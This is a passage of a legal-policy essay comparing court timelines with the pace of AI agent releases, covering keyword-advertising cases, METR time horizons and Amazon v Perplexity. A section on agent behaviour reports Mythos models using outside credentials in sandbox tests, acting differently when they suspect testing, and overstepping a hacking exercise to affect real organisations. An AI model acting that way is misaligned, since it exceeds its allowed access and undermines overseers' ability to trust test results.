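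Hyman and Franklyn concede that fear of lawsuits may have kept some competitors away. The results were also unstable. When they repeated the searches in February 2011, the average number of paid links on Yahoo had fallen from about seven to one.

Judges may still have decided individual cases correctly, because a judge who has to say whether one advertisement is misleading does not need to know who else buys keywords. The pattern matters when a court makes a rule for everybody. If buyers in France resembled those in the American data, a lasting rule like the early French one against selling trademarks as keywords would mostly have affected shops that stocked the brand and sites that helped people find it. Those firms were seldom in court, because trademark owners had less reason to sue them.

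### The natural experiment in France and Germany

In *Trademarks, Triggers, and Online Search*, Bechtold and Tucker (2014) studied what people actually did instead of asking them in a survey what they would do. They used Google's decision to stop blocking trademarks in September 2010 as a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one condition much as an experimenter would.

The researchers had records of 5.38 million website visits by 20,149 internet users in France and Germany (Ermert, 2015, *Researchers Find Liberalised Google Keywords Not Harmful To Trademarks*). For each search that included a trademark, they checked whether the user reached the owner's site within ten minutes, and compared the results before and after the change.

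They also sorted the searches by probable purpose. Someone who types only "iPhone" may well be trying to reach Apple's site (a navigational search), while someone who types "iPhone battery repair Paris" probably wants information or a service. About 80% of the searches were non-navigational.

On average, the policy change made almost no difference to how often people reached the trademark owner's site, because two opposite effects roughly cancelled out. Navigational searches became 9.2% less likely to lead to the owner's site, while non-navigational searches became 14.7% more likely to do so. Both effects were stronger for lesser-known trademarks.

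These changes can cancel out, even though one group is four times the size of the other, if people in the larger group seldom visited the owner's site to begin with. Suppose 120 of 200 navigational searches and 80 of 800 other searches used to end at the owner's site. The owner loses about 11 visits from a 9.2% fall in the first group and gains about 12 from a 14.7% rise in the second.

In *More Evidence That Competitive Keyword Advertising Benefits Trademark Owners*, Goldman took the result as a serious challenge to owners who feared that rivals would hijack their customers. The result is good evidence against a large overall loss of visitors, but much weaker evidence about confusion. Some of the people behind the 9.2% fall may have mistaken a rival's advertisement for the owner's, while others may have chosen a better offer. Trademark law treats these two groups in opposite ways, but they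 look the same in the browsing records. Tushnet raised this objection when Bechtold presented the work in 2013. The records also didn't show purchases, because they left out part of each web address to protect privacy.

The rise in non-navigational visits is also hard to explain. The legal blog Written Description (2014) suggested that owners might have begun to buy more advertisements on their own names, or that Google might have changed its ranking of ordinary results. The first would be an indirect effect of the new policy, and the second would be a coincidence. The data did not distinguish clicks on advertisements from clicks on ordinary results, so they can't show which explanation is right.

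An American study supports the same conclusion about lost visitors. Chiou and Tucker (2012), in *How Does the Use of Trademarks by Third-Party Sellers Affect Online Search?*, examined what happened to hotels after Google let resellers use trademarks in the text of their advertisements in 2009. According to Franklyn and Hyman's summary, people clicked less on the paid advertisements and more on the hotel's own unpaid link.

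### What judges had to go on

Judges had very little of this evidence when they needed it. Franklyn and Hyman published their surveys nine years after the *Playboy* ruling and two years after *Network Automation*. Bechtold and Tucker could not have done their study before *Google France*, because that ruling prompted the policy change they studied.

The evidence that did reach judges came mostly from experts paid by the parties. Franklyn and Hyman found thirteen surveys by such experts, from eleven cases. The two for defendants found consumer confusion of no more than 2% and below 10%. The eleven for plaintiffs, one of which questioned only 17 people, found 12% to 96%. When American Airlines sued Google, its expert found 20% to 32% confusion and Google's found 0% to 2%.

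Some of the most useful evidence was in Google's own 2004 studies of user confusion, done five years before Rosetta Stone sued. The Fourth Circuit described some of the results in its 2012 opinion, but the studies themselves were still under seal a year later, when Franklyn and Hyman were trying to have them released. One advantage of courts is that litigation can bring out facts that outside researchers can't get, but only after somebody has sued and only if the parties don't settle first. The same would apply to an AI developer's records of how its agents fail.

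Judges could have made more use of the evidence that was already public. In a 2004 survey that Franklyn and Hyman cite, 62% of people did not know that search engines showed both paid and unpaid results. But many judges relied on their own impressions. Goldman complains that appeals judges, who should not normally find facts, make up facts about consumers "all the time". In *Lerner & Rowe*, the judges were confident that a reasonable shopper knows how Google's page works, and thought that someone who types a firm's exact name will be especially careful. Judges used to infer from the same behaviour that the person was devoted to the brand but easily misled.

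Goldman wants judges to demand better evidence from the parties, to consult published research if the parties have none, and otherwise to assume nothing. The last step is difficult because a judge who assumes nothing must still decide the case, and the side with the burden of proof then loses. In a trademark suit, that is usually the trademark owner.

There are also reasons to let judges make a few assumptions. Franklyn and Hyman accept that proving every fact would cost too much. Tushnet argues that the "reasonable consumer" is partly a legal standard for how much attention people ought to pay, so a court may expect shoppers to learn that not every use of a brand name is authorised. But a survey can test a judge's claim that shoppers do understand the results page, and in 2012 most people did not. Shoppers may have understood it better by 2024, but the judges in *Lerner & Rowe* inferred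 this from how widely Google is used.

Good evidence of this kind takes time. Franklyn and Hyman took three years from their first survey to publication. Google changed its results page in the meantime, but their findings were still useful because the page worked much the same way. By the time a three-year study of how people understand an AI agent was published, the developer would probably have replaced the agent several times.

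## How long courts take and how fast agents change

Three years is also roughly how long a civil case takes to reach trial in an American federal court. Whether courts are too slow for AI agents depends on how long cases last, how often developers release new versions, and how often a new version changes something the court relied on. Courts publish figures on how long cases last, but the American figures for the same year differ by a factor of five, depending on what the courts count.

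### What the official figures count

According to the U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*, the median civil case in the year to 30 June 2026 took 6.9 months from filing to any kind of ending, including a settlement or the plaintiff dropping the case. For the few cases that went to trial, the median was 33.7 months. Of the civil cases still open, 26.2% were more than three years old.

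The 6.9-month median is a poor guide to how long technology disputes take. Prisoners' petitions made up about 30% of the civil cases filed that year, and intellectual property cases about 5%. The median also depends on how many old cases courts close. It was 22.5 months a year earlier, in the year to June 2025, when courts closed an unusually large number of old cases and the number of open civil cases more than three years old fell from 261,163 to 124,112. Closing old cases raises the median, so courts look slower while they clear a backlog, and the later fall to 6.9 months does not mean that judges became three times as fast.

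U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* groups the 355,243 cases that ended in the year to September 2025 by the stage they had reached. About 52,000 ended without any action by the court, after a median of 5.1 months. Only 1,462, or 0.4%, reached trial, after a median of 30.7 months. The median wait for a trial also varies by district. In the year to June 2026, it was 33.1 months in Massachusetts, 57.1 in the Eastern District of New York and 66.4 in Washington, D.C.

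These figures cover only the district court and don't include appeals. In *Network Automation*, the Ninth Circuit took about ten months to reverse the injunction, and in *Lerner & Rowe*, about seventeen months passed between the district court's ruling and the appellate ruling. If those two cases are typical, a dispute that goes through a trial and an appeal will last around four years. Most of the important keyword rulings came sooner because they arose from injunctions or from decisions without a trial.

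The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice* gives an average of 16.9 months for preliminary references in 2025. The average has stayed between 16.7 and 17.3 months since 2021. It excludes references that ended without a ruling, for example because the national court withdrew its question. The institution's press release, *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026), gives a similar figure of 16.7 months, down from 17.7, for all types of proceeding.

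*Google France* took 22 months, *Remling* more than 27 and *Interflora* about 28, all longer than today's average. That average also excludes time in the national courts, which in the Viaticum case was longer than the reference itself. The average is unlikely to fall much soon, because the CJEU completed 561 references in 2025 and had 772 waiting at the end of the year, about sixteen and a half months of work at that rate.

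### Whether other law settles faster

These statistics measure single cases, but keyword advertising took many cases to settle. To judge whether that was unusually slow, we need to compare it with another legal question over several decades. *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) traces the "economic loss rule" through decades of American construction disputes.

The rule limits negligence suits over purely financial losses. If a builder fits windows badly and they let in the rain, the owner can't sue for negligence to recover the cost of refitting them, though she may have a claim under her contract. She can sue for negligence if the rain ruins her furniture. Nearly all states accept a few exceptions, such as fraud by the builder. Some courts have also added what the study calls "idiosyncratic" exceptions, which other courts reject. If the law were settling,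 these idiosyncratic exceptions should have become rarer over time.

Niblett and colleagues read all 461 state appellate decisions they could find from 1970 to 2005 on the economic loss rule in construction disputes, which generally bars tort claims for purely financial losses. Courts applied an exception in 171 of them, and in 57 the exception was idiosyncratic. Idiosyncratic exceptions fell to about 10% of cases by the mid-1990s, but then increased again. Colorado's courts held that builders owe homeowners a duty of care that the rule does not affect, while a court in neighbouring Utah rejected the same duty on similar facts. The researchers say they would have concluded that the law had converged if they had written ten years earlier.

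Building methods hardly changed over those 35 years, so changing technology can't explain why the law failed to settle. The study points to plaintiffs changing their claims, the parties' relative economic power, and federal rulings that state courts did not have to follow. Its result counts against the hopeful version of the theory that Gennaioli and Shleifer published three years earlier, and Shleifer co-wrote both papers.

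By this standard, the law on keyword advertising settled fairly quickly. American appeals courts took about ten years to agree that selling a keyword is a "use in commerce", and the CJEU's rule for advertisers was complete after nearly eight. The comparison is imperfect, because fifty state court systems have more room to disagree than thirteen federal circuits reading one statute. The economic loss rule also falls on the disputed border between contract and negligence law, and Niblett and colleagues expected less controversial rules to converge faster. One study of one rule can't establish what is typical, but it is evidence that the keyword cases weren't unusually slow.

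Levmore (2019), in *Convergence and Then Downstream Divergence in Torts and Other Law*, argues that legal systems predictably agree on broad aims, such as discouraging theft and carelessness, and then diverge in the details. The keyword cases fit this pattern quite well. Courts on both sides of the Atlantic accept that a business may advertise against a rival's name if it does so clearly, but they still differ on who "uses" the mark and how much confusion is too much. Developers of AI agents may likewise get the broad answers fairly early and wait much longer for the details. The study of the economic loss rule also gives reason for caution in dating when any doctrine "settles", because a later court can unsettle it, as Judge Desai proposed to do in *Lerner & Rowe*.

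### Answers within months

Courts can go much faster when they choose to. The best-known British example began in spring 2020, when the pandemic closed thousands of businesses and many insurers refused to pay under policies that covered interruptions to trade. On 9 June, the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, sued eight insurers and asked the High Court to interpret 21 sample policy wordings. The court heard the case over eight days in July and ruled on 15 September. The appeal went straight to the Supreme Court, which ruled in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* on 15 January 2021.

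The country's highest court gave a final answer about seven months after the suit began. The regulator thought the answer might affect some 700 types of policy and 370,000 policyholders. Even at that speed, the court overruled a 2010 decision that had favoured insurers.

Several things made this possible. The dispute mainly concerned the meaning of written contracts, and the two sides agreed on most facts, so the judges did not have to spend weeks hearing witnesses. The insurers had agreed to take part. The regulator wanted a ruling more than money, which removed the usual reason to settle. The courts also gave the case priority. Even so, policyholders and insurers kept litigating for years over wordings and losses that the test case had not covered.

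This procedure could suit a question about agents if the parties can agree on how the software works. It could probably be used to decide whether a website's terms bind a customer's agent. It would not suit a claim that a developer was careless in testing its agent, because the parties would disagree about the facts and the developer would hold most of the evidence. American federal courts would also need a real dispute, because the Constitution does not let them give advice on hypothetical ones.

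The CJEU has two fast procedures. In 2025, references took an average of 7.4 months under the expedited procedure and 3.4 months under the urgent one. They are fast largely because the CJEU rarely allows them. Between 2021 and 2025, it granted 15 requests for the expedited procedure and refused 159, and it granted 28 requests for the urgent procedure and refused 67. The urgent procedure covers only fields such as asylum, child custody and criminal justice, so a dispute over a shopping agent could not use it. The CJEU could expedite such a case, but if it expedited a hundred a year, they would have to wait behind one another.

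A specialist court may be a more lasting way to save time. The Unified Patent Court, which opened in June 2023, hears patent cases for a group of EU countries. Its infringement actions take 13 months on average, according to ip fray's *UPC infringement actions average 13 months, 2025 annual report reveals*. That is much shorter than the 33.7 months an American civil case takes to reach trial, though the two figures measure different things.

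Lawyers and judges can also answer a legal question without a lawsuit. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and judges, consulted in May 2019 on whether cryptoassets such as bitcoin can be property in English law. In November it published a legal statement concluding that they can. In December a High Court judge adopted its reasoning in *AA v Persons Unknown*, a case about a ransom paid in bitcoin. Parliament confirmed by statute that such assets can be property in December 2025, six years after the taskforce's statement.

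The taskforce was quick because it had no facts to establish and no parties to wait for. Because it was not deciding a case, its statement bound nobody until judges adopted it, and the judge in the bitcoin case had heard from only one side. Such a statement works best where experts largely agree and people mainly need reassurance. A panel would probably have split on a question like "use in commerce", which divided American judges for years, or issued a statement that gave firms too much confidence.

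### Measuring how agents change

The most widely cited measure of progress in agents comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In simplified form the curve is

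P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the "time horizon". When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time. A horizon of five hours therefore means that the agent has an even chance on a task that would take a person five hours. It does not mean that the agent can work for five hours unattended, and the agent usually finishes much sooner than the person would.

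In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 130.8 days since 2023. At the faster rate, it would grow about fifteenfold during an average CJEU reference, and at the slower rate about sixfold. A single release can also bring a large jump. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the estimate rose from about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later.

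Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the twelve-hour estimate literally, and its range of uncertainty ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few tasks long enough to test the best models, and since May 2026 it has warned that its measurements above sixteen hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) said in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

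Outsiders have checked METR's method. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

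Naam (2026) raises a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing estimates based on METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. At an 80% success rate, the chart-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap is unsurprising, because METR uses tidy, self-contained tasks and acknowledges that agents do worse on messy ones. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Agents are clearly improving fast, but nobody can give a court a dependable figure for how fast they are improving at ordinary work.

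The interval between releases is easier to establish for most legal purposes. METR (2026) published summaries of its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September (84 days later) and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (69 days after that). The average interval is about two and a half months, the same as the gap between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. This is a reasonable working figure, although these models all come from one company and a business may keep an agent on an older model for some time.

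Even specialist testers struggle to keep up with this schedule. In a November summary, METR called Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", based on observations from 23 September and an early version of the model. The findings were almost seven weeks old when published, even though METR had the developer's cooperation and no opposing lawyers.

#### What the agents do

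Judges will usually care more about what an agent does during a task than about how long a task it can finish. The clearest recent evidence on such behaviour comes from tests in which Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened, isolated environment and recorded whether they used files or credentials, such as passwords or access keys, from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2, released five months later, in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports the same improvement.

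The drop from 39% to 3.1% is more than twelvefold and happened within two releases. An expert witness who had tested Mythos 5 in the summer would have described that model accurately but given the court a very misleading account of the model on sale in November. The improvement may, however, be smaller in real use. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

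Mythos 5 also misbehaved outside Anthropic's own tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave it a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. A lawsuit over one of those nine runs would have raised Schauer's worry about vivid cases, because the judge would have seen what the model could do but would have needed the other runs to learn how often it did it.

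### Releases per case

Dividing the length of a case by the interval between releases gives the number of new models to expect before the ruling. *Lerner & Rowe* lasted 1,140 days from the filing of the suit to the appellate ruling. If a case about Mythos took as long, and Anthropic kept up its 2026 average of 76.5 days, the developer would release about fifteen models in the meantime:

1,140 / 76.5 ≈ 14.9

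Suppose a dispute over access to a website, like the one between Amazon and Perplexity, goes from complaint to appellate ruling in nine months. That is about 274 days, or enough time for 3.6 releases. The table uses the same interval between releases for the other proceedings.

| Proceeding | Length | New models at one every 76.5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Louis Vuitton's suit against Google, to the CJEU's answer | About 77 months | 31 |
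| *Lerner & Rowe*, to the appellate ruling | 37 months | 15 |
| Median American civil case that reaches trial | 33.7 months | 13 |
| Average CJEU reference, without the national stages | 16.9 months | 7 |
| Hypothetical nine-month case about an agent | 9 months | 4 |
| British insurance test case, to the Supreme Court's ruling | 7 months | 3 |
| Average urgent CJEU reference | 3.4 months | 1 |

No realistic reform would make courts fast enough to decide a case before the next model is released. Even the CJEU's fastest procedure takes longer than the interval between releases, and it isn't open to commercial disputes. If every new model made pending cases pointless, courts would have no useful role in governing agents, however well they managed their caseloads.

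The keyword cases are a reason to doubt this. At one stage of *Interflora*, Google was relabelling its advertisements about every five or six months, nearly half as often as Anthropic released new versions of Mythos. The CJEU's test still fitted the advertisements.

### When a new model outdates a ruling

A new model makes a ruling outdated only if it changes a fact the ruling depended on. The number of releases is therefore an upper limit on how often new models can do this, and the actual number depends on what the court decided.

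A new model can make a ruling outdated. Suppose a hospital group asks a judge to bar a supplier from running its ordering agent on the group's network. The judge must predict whether the agent will do harm, and the main evidence is a test in which the underlying model used credentials from outside its environment in 39% of scenarios. She grants the injunction. Five months later, the supplier switches to a model that does so in 3.1% of scenarios. The prediction behind the order no longer holds, so the supplier has a good argument for lifting it.

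Suppose a court rules that an agent must identify itself to any website on request. The developer then releases a model with a time horizon of twelve hours, up from five. This is a big advance by METR's measure, but the ruling applies as well as before because the question is still whether the agent identifies itself. The same would be true after ten more releases.

The fall from 39% to 3.1% would not matter to every case either. If the older model had already broken into the hospital's records, the hospital could still claim compensation, because the claim concerns what that version did on that day. A holding that it is unlawful to use someone else's credentials without permission would also still apply, since the newer model would break the rule less often but not stop breaking it. Greater capability can matter indirectly, though. If a court held a user responsible because she could have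 watched every step, that reasoning would be weaker once agents handled jobs so long that nobody would watch them throughout.

A rough model shows how much depends on the kind of question. Let q be the chance that any one release changes a deciding fact, and n the number of releases during the case. If the releases are independent of each other, the chance that the ruling still fits on the day it arrives is

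(1 − q)^n

With q at 5%, the nine-month case has an 83% chance of producing a ruling that still fits, and a case as long as *Lerner & Rowe* has a 47% chance. With q at 20%, the chances are 45% and 4%. The slow case about a durable fact (47%) does slightly better than the fast case about a fragile one (45%), so choosing a durable fact to rule on can help as much as ruling two years sooner.

Nobody has measured q for AI agents. The keyword cases suggest that it is low for a general test and much higher for evidence about what users understand or how a product behaves. The releases aren't independent either, because developers read judgments. A company that loses because its agent stores customers' passwords may change that feature within weeks. Sometimes this is what the court wanted, but sometimes the company changes only the fact the judge mentioned and continues the same conduct, so the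 other side has to sue again. A judge can make such workarounds harder by basing the ruling on the conduct that caused the harm, such as entering an account without permission, rather than on the technical means.

The evidence may disappear before the law goes out of date. This problem is worse with agents than it was with the late screenshots in *Lerner & Rowe*. A screenshot shows what a page looked like, but a log of one incident can't show how often the same model would have done the same thing. To find that out, the injured party's expert has to run the old model many times with the same tools and instructions. The developer may have withdrawn it by then, and tests on its replacement could be wrong by a factor of twelve. In disputes over behaviour, an early court order to preserve the old model may therefore help the injured party more than an early trial.

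## The first rulings on who acts when an AI agent acts

When the parties broadly agree on what the software did, the dispute is about whose act it was, and the court doesn't have to test old models. Most laws apply to what people and companies do, so if a program makes a false promise or accesses an account, a judge has to attribute the act to somebody, such as the user, the business that deployed the program or the company that built it.

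The most important ruling so far on who acts when an AI agent acts came on 4 August 2026 in Amazon's suit against Perplexity, nine months after Amazon sued. Even *Network Automation*, the quickest of the leading keyword appeals, took more than a year. Courts had already partly answered the question in two earlier cases about simpler software.

### A chatbot's promise and a software company's rejections

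In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, so the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had denied responsibility for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, like any other page.

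*Mobley v. Workday* began in California in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplies software to other businesses, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools, and got none of them. American discrimination law covers employers and their "agents", in the legal sense of people or firms that act on someone else's behalf. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be such an agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated the rejection of candidates to it. One rejection had arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after Mobley applied. Lin's ruling only let the claim continue. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

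Neither decision binds other courts, but both suggest that the company that used or supplied the software is responsible for what it does. In both cases the software worked for a business, whereas Comet's assistant works for the customer who gives it a task. This gave Perplexity an argument that Air Canada and Workday did not have.

### From complaint to reversal

Before Perplexity released Comet in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products were not allowed in the Amazon store, and it repeated this after the release. The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a short text with which a browser identifies itself to websites. Perplexity chose not to identify its AI agent in this string, although doing so would have let Amazon block it. Amazon still detected the agent and blocked it for a time. The parties disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly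 altered the string to get past the block.

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the CFAA and a similar California statute and asked for a preliminary injunction. Judge Maxine Chesney heard the request in March 2026, indicated it was a close call, and granted it in a short written order. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, she also told Perplexity to destroy the data Comet had obtained.

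The order never took effect. Chesney delayed it for seven days, Perplexity appealed the next day, and the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March. Customers could keep using Comet on Amazon, whereas Marks and Spencer had to obey the flawed injunction against it while it appealed.

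The Ninth Circuit also expedited the appeal. It ruled 54 days after hearing argument on 11 June, whereas the Second Circuit took a year after argument in *Rescuecom*. Lawyers would have struggled to predict the outcome. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity's Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026) described a panel that was sceptical of Perplexity and had trouble with both sides' arguments, but the same three judges ruled for Perplexity.

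### Why the user was the one who "accessed" Amazon

Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer, done so without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Judge Milan Smith, writing for the panel, decided the case on the first point, so he did not decide whether Amazon's refusal made the visits unauthorised, which the companies had been arguing about since before Comet's release.

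The judges took their clearest account of the technology from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which EFF, a digital rights group, filed with four other organisations, including Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Screenshots and instructions pass between the customer's browser and Perplexity's servers, but only the browser exchanges data with Amazon's servers. Airlines, retailers and news publishers also filed briefs, which supports Fuller's point that a ruling on access affects many people outside the case. The EFF brief also shows that outsiders can sometimes supply facts the court needs.

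Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the store's website. Amazon replied that Safari acts only when the user tells it to, while Comet's assistant acts autonomously on directions from Perplexity's servers.

Each side relied on a precedent. Amazon cited *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a site that let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. The court held Power liable under the CFAA because it kept accessing Facebook with its users' permission after Facebook had told it to stop. Amazon argued that Perplexity had likewise used its customers' permission to enter a site whose owner had refused it access.

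Smith answered that the earlier panel had assumed that Power "accessed" Facebook and had discussed only whether that access was authorised. A point that a court assumes is not part of its holding, so the new panel was free to decide it. Smith acknowledged, though, that the earlier opinion implied access. He wrote that the two cases differed in several respects but explained only this difference.

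Perplexity cited *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 ruling by a California district court. BrandTotal's browser extension recorded data that Facebook had already sent to the extension's users. The judge held that collecting data from a user's computer did not count as accessing Facebook's servers. Smith thought this case was also an imperfect match, because Comet's assistant navigates the site and doesn't just record the data sent to the user.

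With no close precedent, the panel turned to the statute's words. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, so the assistant could not be the one accessing it. Smith called it "a tool, not a person". The Supreme Court had held in 2021 that access means entering a computer system or part of one, so the panel had to decide whether Perplexity had used the tool to enter Amazon's system. The panel said that the user had entered, with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity did not enter merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

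The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read a genuinely ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, and its words have the same meaning in a civil suit, so the rule applies there too. If Perplexity's access was unauthorized, a shopper who asked Comet to buy something might be helping Perplexity commit a federal crime, and the judges doubted that Congress had intended that.

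Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. Its complaint that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method seemed abstract to the panel, since customers had chosen to use the assistant. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon's. Perplexity said it had already dealt with the risks.

The judges kept their ruling narrow. They said they were not creating a legal regime for agents, left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as in tort, and confined the ruling to the technology "only as presented in the filings". They also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with its customers. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, they decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the facts then available.

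### What can be said for Amazon

Amazon's case is stronger than the result suggests. *Power Ventures* was about a company that acted inside another company's site with its users' consent, although the site's owner had refused permission. The panel could avoid following that case only by treating the question of access as open. It also moved rather quickly from calling the assistant a tool to calling it the user's tool, when Perplexity was arguably using it too.

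Suppose a shop has banned a delivery company. A customer buys a wheeled robot from that company and asks it for paper towels, and the company's staff steer the robot into the shop from their office. Most people would say the company had entered the shop, even though the customer owned the robot. Amazon itself used a paper-towel example when it asked for a rehearing, MediaPost reported. A Comet user may ask for paper towels without naming a store. Perplexity's system then chooses Amazon, presents the customer's saved login details and clicks through the pages. In Amazon's view, that customer never decided to visit Amazon.

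The California claim was perhaps Amazon's better one, because that statute covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or *causes* it to be accessed. Perplexity's instructions arguably cause every click. In only two paragraphs, the panel accepted that "access" might be broader under California law, but said the question was still which person had accessed the site or caused the access, and gave the same answer.

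However, Amazon chose a statute that can carry prison sentences, and the worry about turning ordinary shoppers into accomplices is legitimate. Amazon also launched its own shopping agents in 2025, so a power to exclude other companies' agents under an anti-hacking law would protect its business as well as its customers' accounts. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, recalled calling the district court's order "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents. That is harsh, given how little precedent Chesney had, but the appeals judges found that she had analysed access wrongly.

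### How a different design could change the answer

The panel expressly left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the assistant so closely that Perplexity itself would be entering Amazon's servers. Several fairly ordinary product decisions would raise that question.

The most obvious change is moving the browser to Perplexity's own data centre, which would let tasks continue after the customer closed her laptop. Perplexity's computers would then request pages from Amazon directly.

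Who chooses the shop could also matter. "Buy this kettle on Amazon" makes the visit look like the customer's act, while "find me a kettle" leaves the choice to Perplexity's system. If she gives a standing instruction such as "keep the cupboard stocked" and the assistant visits Amazon every fortnight for a year, the twenty-sixth visit is even harder to attribute to her. The developer's purpose might count too. Power's invitations helped it gain users, and a developer that used shopping trips to collect prices for its own search engine would look more like Power than like Safari.

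People will probably also give more capable agents vaguer and longer tasks, in which the developer's system makes more of the decisions.

The ruling also gives developers an odd incentive to run assistants on the customer's laptop. In the western states, the CFAA probably doesn't cover a careless assistant that runs there, but it may cover a careful one that runs in the developer's data centre. The reasoning doesn't depend on how safely the agent behaves, partly because the statute is about entry.

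### What has happened since August

On 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, this time before eleven judges, according to Yona. The Software & Information Industry Association supported the request. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that the association argued the panel had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control and had left "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for the agent's actions. This position is notable for a software trade body, whose members might be expected to welcome protection from liability.

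On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's request and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then amended its district court complaint to allege that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradict (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 21 September 2026).

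This is one side's allegation, but if evidence showed that Perplexity's machines do contact Amazon's directly, Amazon could still win despite the August ruling, because the judges relied on the premise that they don't. The appeal was quick partly because the companies had not yet gone through the long exchange of internal documents that precedes an American trial. Ruling before that exchange saved perhaps two years, but risked a decision based on facts that later prove wrong.

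Constantin reports that Amazon has also blocked Meta's Muse from its store without waiting for the courts. A website that can recognise an agent can block it within days, so for many website owners the more important legal question may be whether agents have to identify themselves, which the Ninth Circuit did not decide.

### Two German courts on AI search

In 2026 two German regional courts ruled four days apart on the AI overviews that Google places above its search results, and reached opposite results. These overviews don't shop or fill in forms, so they are not agents in the full sense, but they raise the question of attribution because software composes a statement that no human has written.

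In the Munich case, someone searched in January for the name of a publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had offered. The overview began with "yes", described the publisher's supposed tricks and gave advice for victims. The software had mixed in information about unrelated companies. One source it cited, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publisher. The publisher complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form, which the publisher used. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text.

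The Munich regional court heard the case on 23 April, according to an English translation of the judgment published by PPC Land (2026). On 28 May the court (LG München I, 2026) issued an interim injunction against most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It held that the overview was Google's own statement, because the overview answered the question in its own words and structure and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and controlled its algorithms, so it was responsible for the results.

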